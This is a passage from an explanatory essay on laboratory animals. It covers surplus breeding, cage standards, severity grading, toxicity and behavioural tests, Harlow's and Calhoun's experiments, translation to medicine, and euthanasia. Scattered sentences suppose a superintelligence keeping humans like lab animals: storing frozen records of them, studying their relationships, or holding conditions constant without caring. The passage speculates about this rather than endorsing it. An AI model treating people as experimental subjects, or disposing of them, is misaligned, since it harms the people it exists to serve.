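According to the same group, German statistics leave out animals that die in breeding facilities or in transit to a laboratory. The BfR explains that Britain's annual statistics include altered breeding-colony animals that experienced no suffering. EU rules do not require countries to report these animals every year. Some animals that would count as surplus in Germany therefore count as procedures in Britain.

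### How breeders reduce the surplus

The European Commission asked governments what laboratories were doing about surplus animals. Some laboratories had appointed a coordinator to plan all the breeding at a site, or used software to match births to orders. Others had merged duplicate colonies or required researchers to justify requests for only males or only females. Laboratories also offered spare animals to one another, and the Dutch government helped pay for a system that shows researchers which lines others already have.

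Other measures find uses for surplus animals but don't reduce their number. Staff use them for training, or feed their bodies to reptiles and birds of prey. Some laboratories have widened their rehoming policies to include rats, guinea pigs and llamas, but there are unlikely to be enough homes for millions of mice. Buying from a commercial breeder can just move the surplus to that breeder.

Some zebrafish breeders now test larvae three or four days after fertilisation, which saves tank space. The law covers fish larvae only once they can feed themselves, at about five days, so larvae discarded before then do not appear in the statistics. Whether discarding them this early is better for the fish depends on whether such young larvae can suffer, and on how much they would have suffered as adults before staff killed them.

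### Frozen strains

A laboratory can stop breeding a line without losing it by freezing embryos or sperm in liquid nitrogen at −196 °C. Researchers first produced live mice from frozen embryos in 1972. An embryo contains all of a line's genes, while sperm contains half, which is enough if the line is a standard strain with one added alteration. To revive such a line, a technician thaws the sperm, fertilises eggs from an ordinary C57BL/6 female, and puts the embryos into a foster mother. Some of the pups will carry the alteration, and the laboratory can have a breeding colony again within a few months.

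Freezing also protects a line from fire, infection and mutation. Since 2003 the Jackson Laboratory has periodically rebuilt its main C57BL/6 colony from frozen embryos so that new mutations do not build up. Public archives in Europe, North America and Asia store altered lines and send frozen samples to scientists who want them, so a laboratory need not keep live mice in case someone asks for them.

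Before closing a colony of mice, a careful laboratory thaws a frozen sample to check that it produces healthy pups with the right genes. The laboratory can then stop breeding, and staff usually kill the remaining animals if they aren't needed for an experiment. This saves a considerable amount, and researchers who may want the line again lose little, because it can be kept frozen for decades with no living mice. A superintelligence might treat human groups in the same way, keeping frozen cells or digital records of them.

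## How do laboratory animals live between experiments?

Laboratory animals spend most of their lives in a cage, pen or tank, whether or not anyone is experimenting on them. Official standards set the minimum space for each animal and include rules on warmth, light and company. Many American institutions follow the National Research Council's *Guide for the Care and Use of Laboratory Animals* (2011). The European rules are in Annex III of the European Union's *Directive 2010/63/EU* (2010), whose minimum sizes have applied since January 2017. In Britain, the Animals in Science Regulation Policy Unit's *Code of practice for the care and accommodation of animals* (2026) replaced a 2014 code in June 2026. It keeps most of the European sizes and some larger British ones that predate them.

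### How big is the minimum cage?

The table compares American and European minimums for typical adults. The dog and the macaque, a monkey common in medical research, each live with one companion.

| Animal | Floor per animal, US Guide | Floor per animal, EU | Height, US Guide | Height, EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse, 28 g | 97 cm² | 80 cm² | 12.7 cm | 12 cm |
| Rat, 350 g | 258 cm² | 350 cm² | 17.8 cm | 18 cm |
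| Beagle, 12 kg | 0.74 m² | 2 m² | enough to stand comfortably | 2 m |
| Macaque, 8 kg | 0.40 m² | 1 m² | 76 cm | 1.8 m |

A laboratory mouse's share of the cage floor is about the size of a drinks coaster. EU rules require the whole cage to measure at least 330 cm², slightly more than half a sheet of A4 paper, though real cages are usually somewhat larger. For *Effects of social housing on alcohol intake in mice*, a study in Portland, Oregon, researchers kept four mice in a standard "shoebox" cage of 18.4 by 29.2 cm, a little smaller than an A4 sheet. They gave each cage a cotton square and some paper for a nest. Montana State University's *Rodent Cage Density Guideline* allows up to five adult mice in a cage of almost the same size.

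The minimum floor space for a rat is a little over half an A4 sheet in Europe and about two-fifths of one in the United States. The National Research Council also says animals should be able to adopt their natural postures without touching the ceiling. A cage of the minimum height, 18 cm, is too low for a grown rat to stand on its hind legs, although the Council adds that larger animals may need more room.

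US regulations require each dog to have floor space equal to a square with sides six inches longer than the dog, measured from its nose to the base of its tail. For a beagle, the minimum is a square 86 cm on each side, and a dog 30 inches long must have 9 square feet, or 0.84 m². The EU requires at least 4 m² for two beagles. Laboratories there must provide an outdoor run where possible and may not house a dog alone for more than four hours at a time.

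American and European minimum cage sizes differ most for monkeys. In the United States, a macaque weighing up to 10 kg may be kept in 0.3 m³, roughly the volume of a dishwasher. The European minimum for an adult is 1.8 m³, six times as much, and the cage must be complex enough for the monkey to run, climb and jump. NC3Rs, a British organisation that promotes alternatives to animal experiments and better treatment of the animals, compares these figures because British funders expect the researchers they support to meet high standards abroad too. Its *Minimum space allocations for housing laboratory animals* (2024) reports large discrepancies for dogs, cats, rabbits, pigs and macaques but none for mice.

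The National Research Council says its recommended cage sizes are based on professional judgment and experience. In *Effects of housing density and cage floor space*, Smith, Mabus and colleagues (2005) wanted to replace such judgments with data. They reported that young C57BL/6J mice, the standard black laboratory mouse, could live in half the recommended space without discernible harm. This suggests that a few extra square centimetres do little for a mouse. But Smith and colleagues compared one very small space with another, so their result doesn't show that the recommended space is enough.

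### Warmth, light and noise

Resting mice prefer a much warmer room than people do. Between 26 and 34 °C, their thermoneutral zone, they can keep their body temperature steady without burning extra energy or losing water to cool down. But the National Research Council recommends keeping mouse rooms at 20 to 26 °C to avoid heat stress, and active mice choose cooler places. Mice can tolerate the cooler room if staff give them nesting material and companions to huddle with.

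Mice and rats are active at night, while most staff work by day, so much of the cleaning, weighing and handling takes place when the animals would be asleep. Bright light can damage the eyes of albino animals. The Council considers about 325 lux, roughly the brightness of an office, safe for albino rats, but the rats prefer areas below 25 lux. Light can be 80 times stronger in the top cage of a rack than in the bottom one, so animals in the same experiment may live in very different conditions. Rodents also hear ultrasound from equipment that seems silent to staff.

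### Company, handling and mating

American and European standards treat single housing of social animals as an exception. Staff separate male mice that fight, and researchers house animals alone when they need to know how much each one eats, because measuring the food eaten in a shared cage gives only an average.

Choi, Holm and colleagues (2025) showed in *Housing matters* how much a result can depend on whether mice live alone or in groups. They sent 338 mice of one strain from the same breeder to six animal units in two countries, housed them alone or in fours, and fed them a high-fat or low-fat diet for 12 weeks. Mice living alone gained about 50% less weight and had about 20% better glucose tolerance, a measure of how well the body clears sugar from the blood. Only diet and sex had comparable effects. The type of cage made no difference. Among 104 males, raising the room temperature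 from 22 to 30 °C did not change weight gain either, though it improved glucose tolerance in those on the low-fat diet. Gaining less weight does not necessarily mean a mouse is better off, but researchers testing an obesity drug need to know which mice lived alone.

Handling also affects the animals' welfare. People have traditionally picked up laboratory mice by the tail. In 2010 Jane Hurst and Rebecca West reported that this made mice anxious and more likely to avoid the handler. Mice lifted in a plastic tunnel or in cupped hands approached people more readily and behaved less anxiously in standard tests. A tunnel is cheap, and a calmer mouse is easier to work with. EU rules require laboratories to have programmes that get animals used to handling and train them for procedures.

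Staff decide which animals mate, when, and how long the young stay with their mothers. To maintain an inbred strain, they mate siblings. In the EU, a macaque must stay with its mother for at least eight months, but a wild female macaque normally spends her whole life in her mother's group. In the 2026 study *Finding Mr. Right*, researchers at the University of Guelph in Canada put one of each pair of brothers in a conventional cage and the other in a better one, and found that housing affected how attractive the males were to females. They housed the males with females whose ovaries had been removed, so that the males had company without fights or pups.

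### Does standard housing make rodents ill?

The largest body of evidence is a meta-analysis, *Conventional laboratory housing increases morbidity and mortality in research rodents* (Cait, Cait and colleagues, 2022), which combined the results of 214 studies of 6,495 mice and rats, selected from 10,094 publications. Each study compared conventional cages with "enriched" ones, which had additions such as running wheels, nesting material or things to gnaw and explore. The researchers left out studies in which the conventional animals lived alone and the enriched animals lived in groups, because company could have explained any difference between them.

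Researchers compared rodents in conventional and enriched cages on five experimentally induced conditions that stress makes worse in people. To combine different measurements, they divided the difference between the two groups' averages by the spread within the groups. The conventionally housed animals were worse off on all five conditions, with a standardised difference of 0.71 for cancer, 0.72 for cardiovascular disease, 0.87 for stroke, 0.91 for signs of anxiety and 1.24 for signs of depression. If the results follow a bell curve, the average animal in a conventional cage had worse cancer than about 76% of those in enriched cages, and worse signs of depression than about 89%.

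Conventionally housed animals also had a 48% higher risk of death at any given time (95% confidence interval 25% to 74%). In the studies that allowed the calculation, their median survival was 9% shorter, which is about two months for a mouse that would otherwise live two years.

The direction of these findings is fairly secure. They held for mice and rats and for both sexes, and Cait and colleagues found no sign in the mortality data that unwelcome results had gone unpublished. The cause is less clear, because a wheel was the only addition in 78 of the 160 disease comparisons that they sorted by type of enrichment and in 23 of the 34 mortality comparisons. Much of the benefit may therefore come from exercise, but the researchers could not tell which improvements mattered most. Because the results come from mice and rats, they are weaker evidence about dogs and monkeys.

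Unlimited food is also part of the problem. In 2010 Bronwen Martin and colleagues at the US National Institute on Aging argued that many control animals, the untreated rodents that researchers compare with treated ones, are inactive, obese and poor at regulating blood sugar because they can eat all day and have little else to do. A drug that helps such an animal may only be correcting the effects of overfeeding and inactivity. Martin and her colleagues based their argument on existing research rather than a new experiment, but it fits the finding that running wheels help.

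According to Cait and colleagues, rodents will cross electrified grids to reach a running wheel, and mice may push weights heavier than themselves to get into a better cage. In fields, a wild mouse or rat may range over dozens to hundreds of square metres, and 100 m² is about 1,900 times the floor area of the Portland shoebox. Scientists were curious enough to measure what rodents want, but curiosity alone did not lead most laboratories to provide it. Most cages worldwide still contain little more than food, water and bedding.

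### What do the animals gain?

Laboratory animals normally have food and clean water at all times. They have no predators, and many live in colonies free of common infections. EU rules require a competent person to check every animal at least once a day. They also require separate accommodation for sick or injured animals, and a backup system for essential services in buildings that depend on machinery.

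Laboratory mice that researchers allow to grow old commonly reach two years or more, while most wild house mice die within their first year. Wild lifespans are hard to measure, because a marked mouse that disappears may have died or simply moved away, but this is unlikely to explain such a large difference. The comparison is still misleading, because the laboratory lifespans come from animals that staff leave alive until they die of age or disease, and staff kill most laboratory mice sooner. A surplus pup killed at a few weeks old has gained very little from being safe from predators.

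A laboratory beagle should be compared with a pet dog, which also gets food and veterinary care, and usually a more comfortable home. Humans kept by a superintelligence would be closer to the beagle than to the mouse, at least in countries where people already have enough food and good medical care. People there would gain from being kept only if it gave them something better than what they already have.

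### Does good welfare make good data?

Scientists who want better housing often argue that it would improve their colleagues' results. Chronic stress changes hormones, immunity and metabolism, so a stressed mouse is a poor model of a healthy body. Stress also varies with conditions such as room temperature or the number of mice in a cage, which many papers do not report. Two laboratories can then run the same experiment and get different results without knowing why. The 2022 review *Using Mice to Model Human Disease* calls this an "uncontrolled vivarium experiment" that runs alongside the intended one, a phrase it takes from the researchers Barbee and Turner. A vivarium is the building or room where the animals live.

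Keeping treated and untreated mice in equally bad cages controls for the effect of the cage only when the treatment has the same effect in any housing. Choi and colleagues found a case in which it did not. Living alone changed the liver, body fat and glucose tolerance of mice on a high-fat diet more than those of mice on a low-fat diet. However carefully the two groups were matched, a researcher who kept every mouse alone would therefore have measured a smaller effect of fatty food than one who housed them together.

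Opponents of enrichment worry that it makes animals less alike, which would make a real effect harder to detect. Some mice, for example, may use a wheel all night while others ignore it. The number of animals an experiment needs rises with the square of the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. If enrichment increased the standard deviation by 10%, the researcher would need 21% more animals (1.1² = 1.21).

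The evidence so far suggests that enrichment does not cause a loss of precision. According to the National Research Council, a systematic study of mice in 2004 found none, and other work shows that conditions that make animals more reactive to stress increase variation. Cait and colleagues also found no increase in the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean, across their much larger collection of studies. Badly chosen additions to a cage can still do harm. Shelters and dividers have made males of some mouse strains fight, and researchers use marbles to cause stress in tests of anxiety. The Council therefore treats enrichment as a variable that researchers need to control and report, like temperature or diet.

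Laboratory animals don't always get what is good for them, even if good welfare generally produces good data. A researcher who needs obese mice has a reason to withhold a wheel, because exercise can reduce the obesity under study. NC3Rs' *Housing and husbandry* notes that mice prefer solid floors with bedding and that grid floors can be used only with a strong scientific justification. British laboratories can depart from the minimum standards for scientific reasons if a local ethics body reviews the case and the government approves it. The Animals in Science Regulation Policy Unit lists animal welfare and the reduction of environmental variables among the aims of its code, and asks that any restriction on an animal's basic needs be no longer or more severe than the research requires.

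Cost also limits comfort. Richards reports in *Bigger Rodent Cages Suggested* that when the National Research Council recommended specific cage sizes for mothers with litters, researchers worried that complying would be expensive. Nesting material costs little, and European rules have required shelter or nesting material for laboratory rodents since 2010. Canada followed for mice in 2019. Cait and colleagues noted that the United States still had no such requirement in 2022, although its guidelines recommend nesting material.

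The argument that animals should be treated well because poor care spoils data is weakest for animals that produce no data. Breeding animals need to be healthy enough to raise young, which gives their keepers some reason to treat them well. Poor care of a surplus mouse waiting in a rack doesn't spoil any results. Its comfort depends on the legal minimum and on whether the staff care about it, and a keeper interested only in results would have no reason to do more than keep it alive.

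## What is done to them in experiments?

Some researchers change an animal's food or give it a single injection, while others infect it, operate on it or poison it. Law in Britain and the EU requires them to grade how much each animal suffered, and governments publish the totals. The Home Office reports that researchers graded 1.3% of experimental procedures in Great Britain as severe in 2025. The European Commission reports that 8.7% of uses of animals in the EU and Norway were graded severe in 2023.

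### How researchers grade suffering

The British and European grades are almost the same, except that Britain has a separate grade for procedures that turned out to hurt less than a needle prick. The examples of mild, moderate and severe procedures in the table come from the EU directive on laboratory animals. The British percentages leave out breeding.

| Grade | Meaning | Example | Great Britain, 2025 | EU and Norway, 2023 |
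|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-threshold | Less suffering than a needle prick causes | A change of diet that the animal hardly notices | 17.2% | counted as mild |
| Mild | Slight or brief pain or distress | Taking a small piece of ear or tail | 49% | 51.9% |
| Moderate | A clear disturbance that does not threaten life | Opening the abdomen under anaesthetic, with pain relief afterwards | 28.9% | 36.3% |
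| Severe | A major departure from normal health and well-being | A toxicity test in which animals die of the poison | 1.3% | 8.7% |
| Non-recovery | The animal is under general anaesthetic throughout and never wakes | An operation on a pig that a surgeon does for practice | 4% | 3.1% |

British researchers generally grade an animal's suffering by its worst moment or by everything it went through during the procedure. They leave out harm from transport and housing, so the grades do not cover the illnesses that Cait and colleagues linked to standard cages. Staff who find an animal dead must report the case as severe unless they have good reason to think the animal did not suffer severely before it died. About 1% of British breeding procedures in 2025 were reported as severe, and most of these involved animals that staff found dead, usually without knowing why.

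### Why is the severe share so much higher in the EU?

The British share was 3.4% in 2024, and nearly all of the fall since then came from a drop in Botox testing on mice. Botox is a nerve poison, and manufacturers have long checked the strength of each batch by finding the dose that kills half of a group of mice. British laboratories used 52,213 mice for this in 2024, according to Nation.Cymru. In 2025 they used 412 mice for batch potency tests of any kind. Chris Magee of Understanding Animal Research, a group that defends animal research, credited new testing methods in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to annual statistics on scientific procedures on living animals 2025*. He said severe outcomes in regulatory tests fell from more than 35,000 in 2024 to 3,500 in 2025.

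That is a fall of about 31,500. The total number of severe experimental procedures fell by about 31,000, to the 17,593 listed in Naturewatch's *still too many animals are suffering for science* (2026). The number of severe procedures in the rest of British research therefore hardly changed.

European laboratories still do many of these tests. Batch potency testing accounted for 83,179 severe uses in 2023, and growing antibodies inside mice accounted for another 34,229. Britain no longer grows antibodies this way, and the practice takes place almost entirely in France. But excluding both activities from the European totals lowers the severe share only from 8.7% to about 7.7%.

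Differences in species explain some of the rest. Fish were about 35% of the animals European researchers used for the first time, but 16% of British experimental procedures. Researchers infect fish to test vaccines and study immunity, and they graded about a third of fish uses in immune system research as severe.

Britain and Europe differ most in ordinary research. Outside regulatory testing and routine production, about 8% of European uses were graded severe, compared with about 1.3% of British ones. Until recently, the shares were much closer for regulatory tests, at about 11% in Britain in 2024 and 13.3% in Europe in 2023. A grader has little choice when a poison kills the animal, but has to use judgment when a mouse is weak or in pain after an operation. This suggests that British and European researchers may grade similar suffering differently, although British experiments may also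 be gentler.

Reporting habits can change the figures. Between 2015 and 2017, the share of British breeding procedures graded mild fell and the share graded sub-threshold rose. Home Office inspectors believe this happened because researchers had been using the wrong grade. In Britain, the people who run a project submit its grades, although the Home Office says that vets and a local ethics body check them. The European Commission advises against comparing severity between EU member states, because countries that do a lot of regulatory testing tend to have more severe uses. The published figures cannot show how much of the gap comes from treatment and how much from grading.

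### How much of a chemical kills a rat?

The Botox test is a version of the LD50 (median lethal dose) test, which the British pharmacologist J. W. Trevan introduced in 1927. He wanted a reliable way to measure the strength of drugs such as digitalis, which varied from batch to batch. In the classic test, researchers give groups of animals increasing doses, count the deaths in each group, and estimate the dose that would kill half. They use half because the number of deaths changes most with dose near that point, which makes the estimate more precise. Regulators later asked for the LD50 of many kinds of chemical, and one test could use up to a hundred animals.

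The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that accept one another's safety data, withdrew its guideline for the classic oral test in 2002. It now offers three alternatives that need far fewer animals. In one, the acute toxic class method, a technician withholds a rat's food overnight, then puts one dose of the chemical into its stomach through a tube. Staff watch the rat for 14 days for signs such as tremors, convulsions, diarrhoea and coma.

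Suppose testers start by giving three rats 300 milligrams of a chemical per kilogram of body weight. If no more than one dies, they give the same dose to three more rats. If again no more than one dies, they give another three rats 2,000 milligrams per kilogram. If two of these die, the lethal dose is probably between 300 and 2,000 milligrams per kilogram, and the chemical is labelled "harmful if swallowed". The test has used nine rats and gives only a range for the lethal dose, which is enough to choose the label.

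In the fixed dose procedure, researchers look for clear signs of poisoning and try to avoid deaths. In the up-and-down procedure, they dose one rat at a time, raising the next dose if that rat lives and lowering it if the rat dies.

European laboratories used animals 17,156 times in 2023 to find a lethal dose or a lethal concentration in air or water, 28% fewer than in 2018. They graded 61% of the rodent uses as severe. The people who order these tests want to know how to label, transport and handle a chemical.

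### A mouse with motor neurone disease

British researchers used genetically altered animals in about 550,000 experimental procedures in 2025, or 42% of the total. Most altered animals are not visibly ill. Of the British breeding procedures, 89% involved altered animals that looked and behaved normally, and about 6% involved animals that the alteration harmed.

The SOD1-G93A mouse models amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), the most common form of motor neurone disease, which destroys the nerve cells that control the muscles. In 1994 American researchers reported that they had given mice a mutant form of the human gene *SOD1* that causes an inherited form of ALS. The mice seem healthy at first. At around three months old their hind legs begin to tremble and weaken, and within another month or two most are paralysed and close to death.

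To test a drug, researchers give it to some of the mice and a dummy treatment to their littermates. They weigh the mice, score their movement, and record how long each one lives. They commonly kill a mouse when it can no longer turn itself upright within 30 seconds of being laid on its side, and record that day as its date of death. Pain relief and soft food can make the mouse more comfortable, but researchers cannot prevent the paralysis without losing what they are studying.

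The ALS Therapy Development Institute in Massachusetts reported in 2008 that it had tested more than 70 drugs on 18,000 of these mice. None of the drugs made the mice live longer, though other laboratories had reported several of them as effective. The institute concluded that many earlier experiments had been too small and that researchers had mistaken chance differences between mice for the effect of a drug.

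Tofersen, a later treatment designed to block the *SOD1* gene itself, lengthened the lives of the altered rodents. American regulators approved it in 2023 for people with *SOD1* mutations, a small minority of ALS patients. They relied on a blood marker of nerve damage because the main trial had not shown a clear slowing of the disease. The mouse seems to be a better guide to drugs aimed at its own mutation than to ALS in general.

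### The forced swim test

In the forced swim test, a researcher puts a mouse into a cylinder of water too deep to stand in, with no way out. The mouse swims and scrabbles at the sides, and after a while it mostly floats. The researcher usually takes it out after six minutes and notes how long it floated during the last four. Roger Porsolt and his colleagues introduced the test in 1977. They found that antidepressants made rodents struggle for longer, and interpreted floating as a kind of despair.

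Defenders of the forced swim test point out that most antidepressants known to work in people reduce floating. The test is also quick and cheap, so a company can screen many compounds before choosing which to study further. Stress researchers use it because earlier stress can change how long an animal struggles.

Critics reply that floating may be a sensible way to save energy once a mouse has learned there is no way out, and that a mouse that struggles is not necessarily in a better mood. Antidepressants also change the result within hours or days, but usually take weeks to help people. Stimulants can make a mouse swim more without treating depression. Because researchers judged the test by how well it picked out existing antidepressants, it may miss new drugs that work in another way.

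Critics of the forced swim test have had most success against the claim that a floating mouse is depressed. The Animals in Science Committee, which advises the British government, recommended in 2023 that researchers stop using the test as a model of depression, but still saw some use for it in screening drugs and studying stress. The government's strategy of November 2025 aims to end licences for using the test as a model of depression.

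The forced swim test is already rare in Britain. The Home Office recorded 93 forced swims in 2025, all by mice and all graded moderate in severity. Of these, 53 were part of the Morris water maze, a memory test in which mice learn to find a platform under the water. Researchers may then remove the platform to see where the mice search, leaving them no way out. So no more than 40 mice went through the test in any other form.

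British officials say the distress is brief and causes no lasting harm, and the EU directive treats a forced swim as severe only if the animal swims to exhaustion. Mild and moderate distress is common in other research that nobody plans to stop. The forced swim test is close to an end, probably at least as much because of doubts about what it measures as because of concern for the mice.

### Harlow's infant monkeys

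In the 1950s many psychologists thought that babies became attached to their mothers because their mothers fed them. The psychologist Harry Harlow tested this idea on rhesus monkeys at the University of Wisconsin. He took infants from their mothers the day after birth and put each one with two artificial mothers, according to *Adult Health and Early Life Adversity*. One was wire mesh and the other was covered in terry cloth. Even when only the wire mother gave milk, the infants spent far more time clinging to the cloth one.

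Harlow went on to study monkeys kept without company. *Consequences of early adverse rearing experience (EARE) on development* describes two forms of isolation. In partial isolation, infants lived alone in cages but could see, hear and smell other monkeys. In total isolation, they could not see, hear, smell or touch any other monkey. Those kept this way for many months rocked, clutched themselves and could not play or mate normally. Some females who later became mothers ignored or attacked their babies. To produce something like depression, Harlow also kept young monkeys alone for weeks in a steel chamber with sloping sides, which he called the "pit of despair".

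The experiments with artificial mothers gave strong evidence that comfort matters to infant monkeys independently of food. Psychologists soon applied the results to children. John Bowlby, a British psychoanalyst, had argued since the early 1950s that separating children from their carers could damage their mental health. According to *Evaluating the validity of animal models of mental disorder*, Bowlby used Harlow's monkeys to support his theory of attachment, while Harlow tried to shape his research to support Bowlby. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than if they had worked separately. Bowlby also had observations of children, so it is hard to say how much the monkey experiments added to his case.

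The isolation experiments are harder to defend. If infant monkeys suffer from losing their mothers as human children do, the results apply to children, but the similarity is also a strong reason not to separate the monkeys. The experiments are easier to excuse if the monkeys suffer much less, but they are also less useful. Harlow had good evidence that the suffering was similar and continued the experiments. The EU directive now lists prolonged complete isolation of primates as an example of severe suffering, and *Consequences of early adverse rearing experience* concludes that an ethics review would most likely forbid Harlow's most extreme methods today.

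Harlow, unlike a toxicologist using rats, was deeply interested in what his monkeys felt for one another. He studied their affection by isolating them from other monkeys. This matters for Musk's prediction because a curious superintelligence might find humans' relationships among the most interesting things about them.

### Universe 25

John B. Calhoun, a researcher at the US National Institute of Mental Health, wanted to know what happens to a population with plenty of food. He had kept rats in pens with unlimited food since the 1940s. According to Adams and Ramsden (2017), he believed that crowded rodents could help explain the troubles of crowded cities. He called his most famous mouse enclosure Universe 25.

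In *Death Squared*, Calhoun (1973) lists what usually removes animals from a wild population and explains how he prevented each. Predators could not get in. The mice came from a colony free of epidemic disease, and heating and fans prevented extreme temperatures. The food hoppers had space for 9,500 mice, the water bottles for 6,144, and the nest boxes for 3,840. He also counted emigration as a loss to the population, because animals that leave home often die, and prevented it with walls 1.37 metres high, the top part too smooth to climb.

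John B. Calhoun put four pairs of mice into an enclosure on 9 July 1968. After the first litters arrived, the population doubled about every 55 days until it reached 620, then about every 145 days. It peaked at 2,200. In the wild, young mice that find no place in a group can leave, but here they had to stay and compete with the established adults. Males that lost gathered in the middle of the floor, where they attacked one another. Mothers became aggressive and drove out or abandoned their young.

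Many of the mice born later never learned to court, fight or raise pups. Calhoun named the males among them the "beautiful ones", because they spent their time eating, sleeping and grooming and had no scars. The last pup to survive was born about 600 days after the start. By June 1972 only 122 mice were left, all past breeding age, and by spring 1973 all were dead, according to Distillations.

By about day 700, Calhoun had predicted that the colony would die out. A colleague, Halsey Marsden, moved small groups of the younger mice to uncrowded enclosures, where they still largely failed to breed. The main colony stayed in place for almost three more years and continued to receive food, water and clean bedding, because its extinction was the result Calhoun was recording.

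He ran a smaller colony at the same time and had its mice killed 300 days after the population stopped growing, so that he could check the females' wombs for scars and learn how many had ever been pregnant. Only 18% of the 148 young females had ever conceived. Both colonies had abundant food and shelter, but he let the mice in the larger one live out their lives because he was using it to answer a different question.

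The experiment is weak evidence about what abundance does to people. Calhoun used a single inbred strain and did not run a matching colony with room to leave. The mice also lacked space. At the peak, each had about 30 square centimetres of floor, or roughly 60 counting the nest boxes, which is less than the 80 that European rules now require for an ordinary laboratory mouse. According to Adams and Ramsden, Calhoun blamed the way the space was divided more than the number of mice.

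Calhoun's experiment is better evidence about keepers. He gave the mice food and safety to rule out hunger and danger as causes of the collapse. To the mice, this would have been no different from the care of someone who wanted them to thrive. People whom a superintelligence fed and protected could not tell from this alone whether it cared about them or was holding those conditions constant. Its interest also might not last. Calhoun's institute phased out his work in the late 1970s in favour of research on drugs.

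### What have people gained?

Glatiramer acetate, a treatment for multiple sclerosis (MS), is a well-documented success. In MS, the immune system attacks myelin, the fatty coating around nerve fibres. Injecting guinea pigs with myelin proteins causes a similar disease, with weakness and paralysis. In the late 1960s Michael Sela, Ruth Arnon and Dvora Teitelbaum at the Weizmann Institute in Israel made artificial proteins resembling a myelin protein, expecting them to cause the disease. Instead, one of them, now called glatiramer acetate, protected the guinea pigs against it.

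The group spent years testing the substance in other animals, including monkeys, before trying it in people. In a large American trial, patients who took it had 29% fewer relapses over two years than those who took a placebo, and US regulators approved it in 1996. It does not cure MS, but many people have taken it since. The research that produced it began as an attempt to understand how the disease starts.

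Most treatments that look promising in animals never become medicines. *Analysis of animal-to-human translation shows that only 5% of animal-tested therapeutic interventions* (Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues, 2024) combined 122 reviews covering 367 treatments for 54 diseases. Of the 281 treatments first tested in animals at least ten years earlier, 50% had reached a study in people, 40% a randomised trial, and 5% had been approved.

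Ineichen and colleagues also compared how often animal and human studies of the same treatment reported a benefit, and put the agreement at 86%. This figure is based on the ratio between two success rates, so it is not the chance that a drug that works in mice will work in people. It covers only treatments that had been tried in humans and had at least five animal studies. The researchers counted an improvement in any outcome as a benefit. Early human trials are often small, and many drugs that do well in them fail in larger trials.

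Success also depends on the disease. Regulators approved 20% of the cancer treatments, of which there were only 15, and 1% of the treatments for heart and circulatory disease, including stroke. They approved none of the 16 treatments for mental disorders. That is too few treatments to prove much, but the result does not support the use of tests such as the forced swim.

Animal experiments often differ from medical practice in ways that make a treatment look better. Researchers have commonly tested stroke drugs on young, healthy animals, while most stroke patients are old and have other illnesses. In studies of cardiac arrest, animals received drugs after about 9.5 minutes on average and people after about 19.4 minutes. Better-designed experiments also tend to find smaller effects, as the work on ALS mice did. Some dangers do not occur in the model at all. Animal tests of natalizumab, another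 MS drug, missed a severe brain infection that can occur in patients who take it, because rodents do not carry the virus that causes it.

*The 5% Problem*, a review from July 2026, warns that the approval rate does not directly measure how badly animals predict human results. A company may abandon a useful drug because it costs too much to make or because the trial was poorly designed. But when a drug fails because it does not work in people or harms them, the review says, the animal results were misleading.

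About a third of highly cited animal studies led to randomised trials, according to research summarised in *Animal to human translation* (2019). *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, a review from September 2026, examined 1,257 studies of sudden injuries in small rodents and found that 20% had led to human trials for the same or a related condition. Of the 83 drugs whose outcomes it could classify, only three were new drugs that regulators had approved for the condition tested in the animals, and 29 had approval for a different condition.

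Approval rates leave out much of the value of animal research. A toxicity test is useful when it keeps a dangerous product off the market, and basic research may lead to a treatment decades later or only to a better understanding of the body. Nobody has a good measure of how much basic research eventually helps patients. The evidence supports the view that animal experiments have led to important medicines, but that most individual experiments do not.

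Animals get some of the benefit. In Britain in 2025, animal disease was the largest area of applied research, and 91% of experimental procedures on birds were applied research, mostly on animal disease. A vaccine from this work may protect millions of chickens from an infection. Most of those chickens are farmed for meat and eggs, and the vaccine does not help the birds that researchers infected to test it.

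## How do their lives end?

Staff kill most laboratory animals, usually when a study ends. In 2012, British researchers were using about 3 million mice a year. *Combining Nitrous Oxide with Carbon Dioxide Decreases the Time to Loss of Consciousness*, published that year, reports that they killed virtually all of these mice when their studies ended. Other animals die earlier, from illness or the experiment itself, and a few are used in another study or rehomed.

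### Why kill an animal that has survived a study?

Researchers often need the animal's tissue. To learn whether a drug has damaged a mouse's liver, a pathologist usually has to examine thin slices of it under a microscope, and a neuroscientist may want the whole brain. Blood tests and scans provide only part of this information.

Animals whose tissue nobody needs are still of little use after an experiment. A drug or an operation can leave effects that would distort the next one, so researchers prefer to start with new animals. Many universities also charge researchers for each cage, and mice from a finished study take up space that the next one needs. *Welfare Impact of Carbon Dioxide Euthanasia on Laboratory Mice and Rats* (Turner, Hickman and colleagues, 2020) lists other reasons for killing rodents, including injury, deformity, an infection in the colony, and floods or power failures.

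Some animals reach a humane endpoint, a sign chosen in advance at which staff kill or treat the animal to stop further suffering. A common one is the loss of a fifth of body weight. EU law requires researchers to avoid death as an endpoint as far as possible and to use earlier signs instead.

*Mice lacking cyclophilin B, but not cyclophilin A, are protected* describes a study of liver disease at Scripps Research in California. Staff checked 119 mice every day for weight loss, a hunched posture, an ungroomed coat and dehydration. They killed any mouse in severe discomfort. Killing a mouse at this point, called a humane endpoint, could spare it some suffering. They killed 19 early or found them dead, some without having seen any warning signs, and killed the other 100 when the experiment finished.

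An early endpoint spares more suffering, but it can also cost the researcher the result, as it would in the motor neurone disease experiments.

### How long do they live?

How long a laboratory animal lives depends largely on the research question. In the experiments on killing methods that Turner and colleagues reviewed, most of the adult mice were between 6 and 24 weeks old. A mouse killed at 16 weeks has lived about 15% of a two-year lifespan. Young adult mice are common in other research too, although these experiments are not a representative sample.

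Rats in standard cancer tests live much longer, because tumours take time to grow and the test runs for about two years, which is most of a rat's natural life. The longest routine safety test of a new medicine in beagles usually lasts nine months, so a dog may die before it is two years old. Pet beagles commonly live 12 years or more.

### Reuse and rehoming

The European Union directive on laboratory animals applies to an animal until someone kills it, rehomes it or returns it to a suitable habitat. When a procedure ends, a vet or another competent person decides whether to keep the animal alive. It must be killed if it is likely to remain in moderate or severe pain or distress.

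Researchers may use an animal again if its earlier procedures were no worse than moderate, it has fully recovered, and a vet has considered everything it has been through. The new procedure must normally be no worse than moderate either, unless the animal stays under anaesthetic until it dies. Reuse saves another animal's life but adds to the burden on one that has already suffered. It is uncommon except among horses kept for their blood. The European totals for 2023 imply that about 1.4% of uses were repeats.

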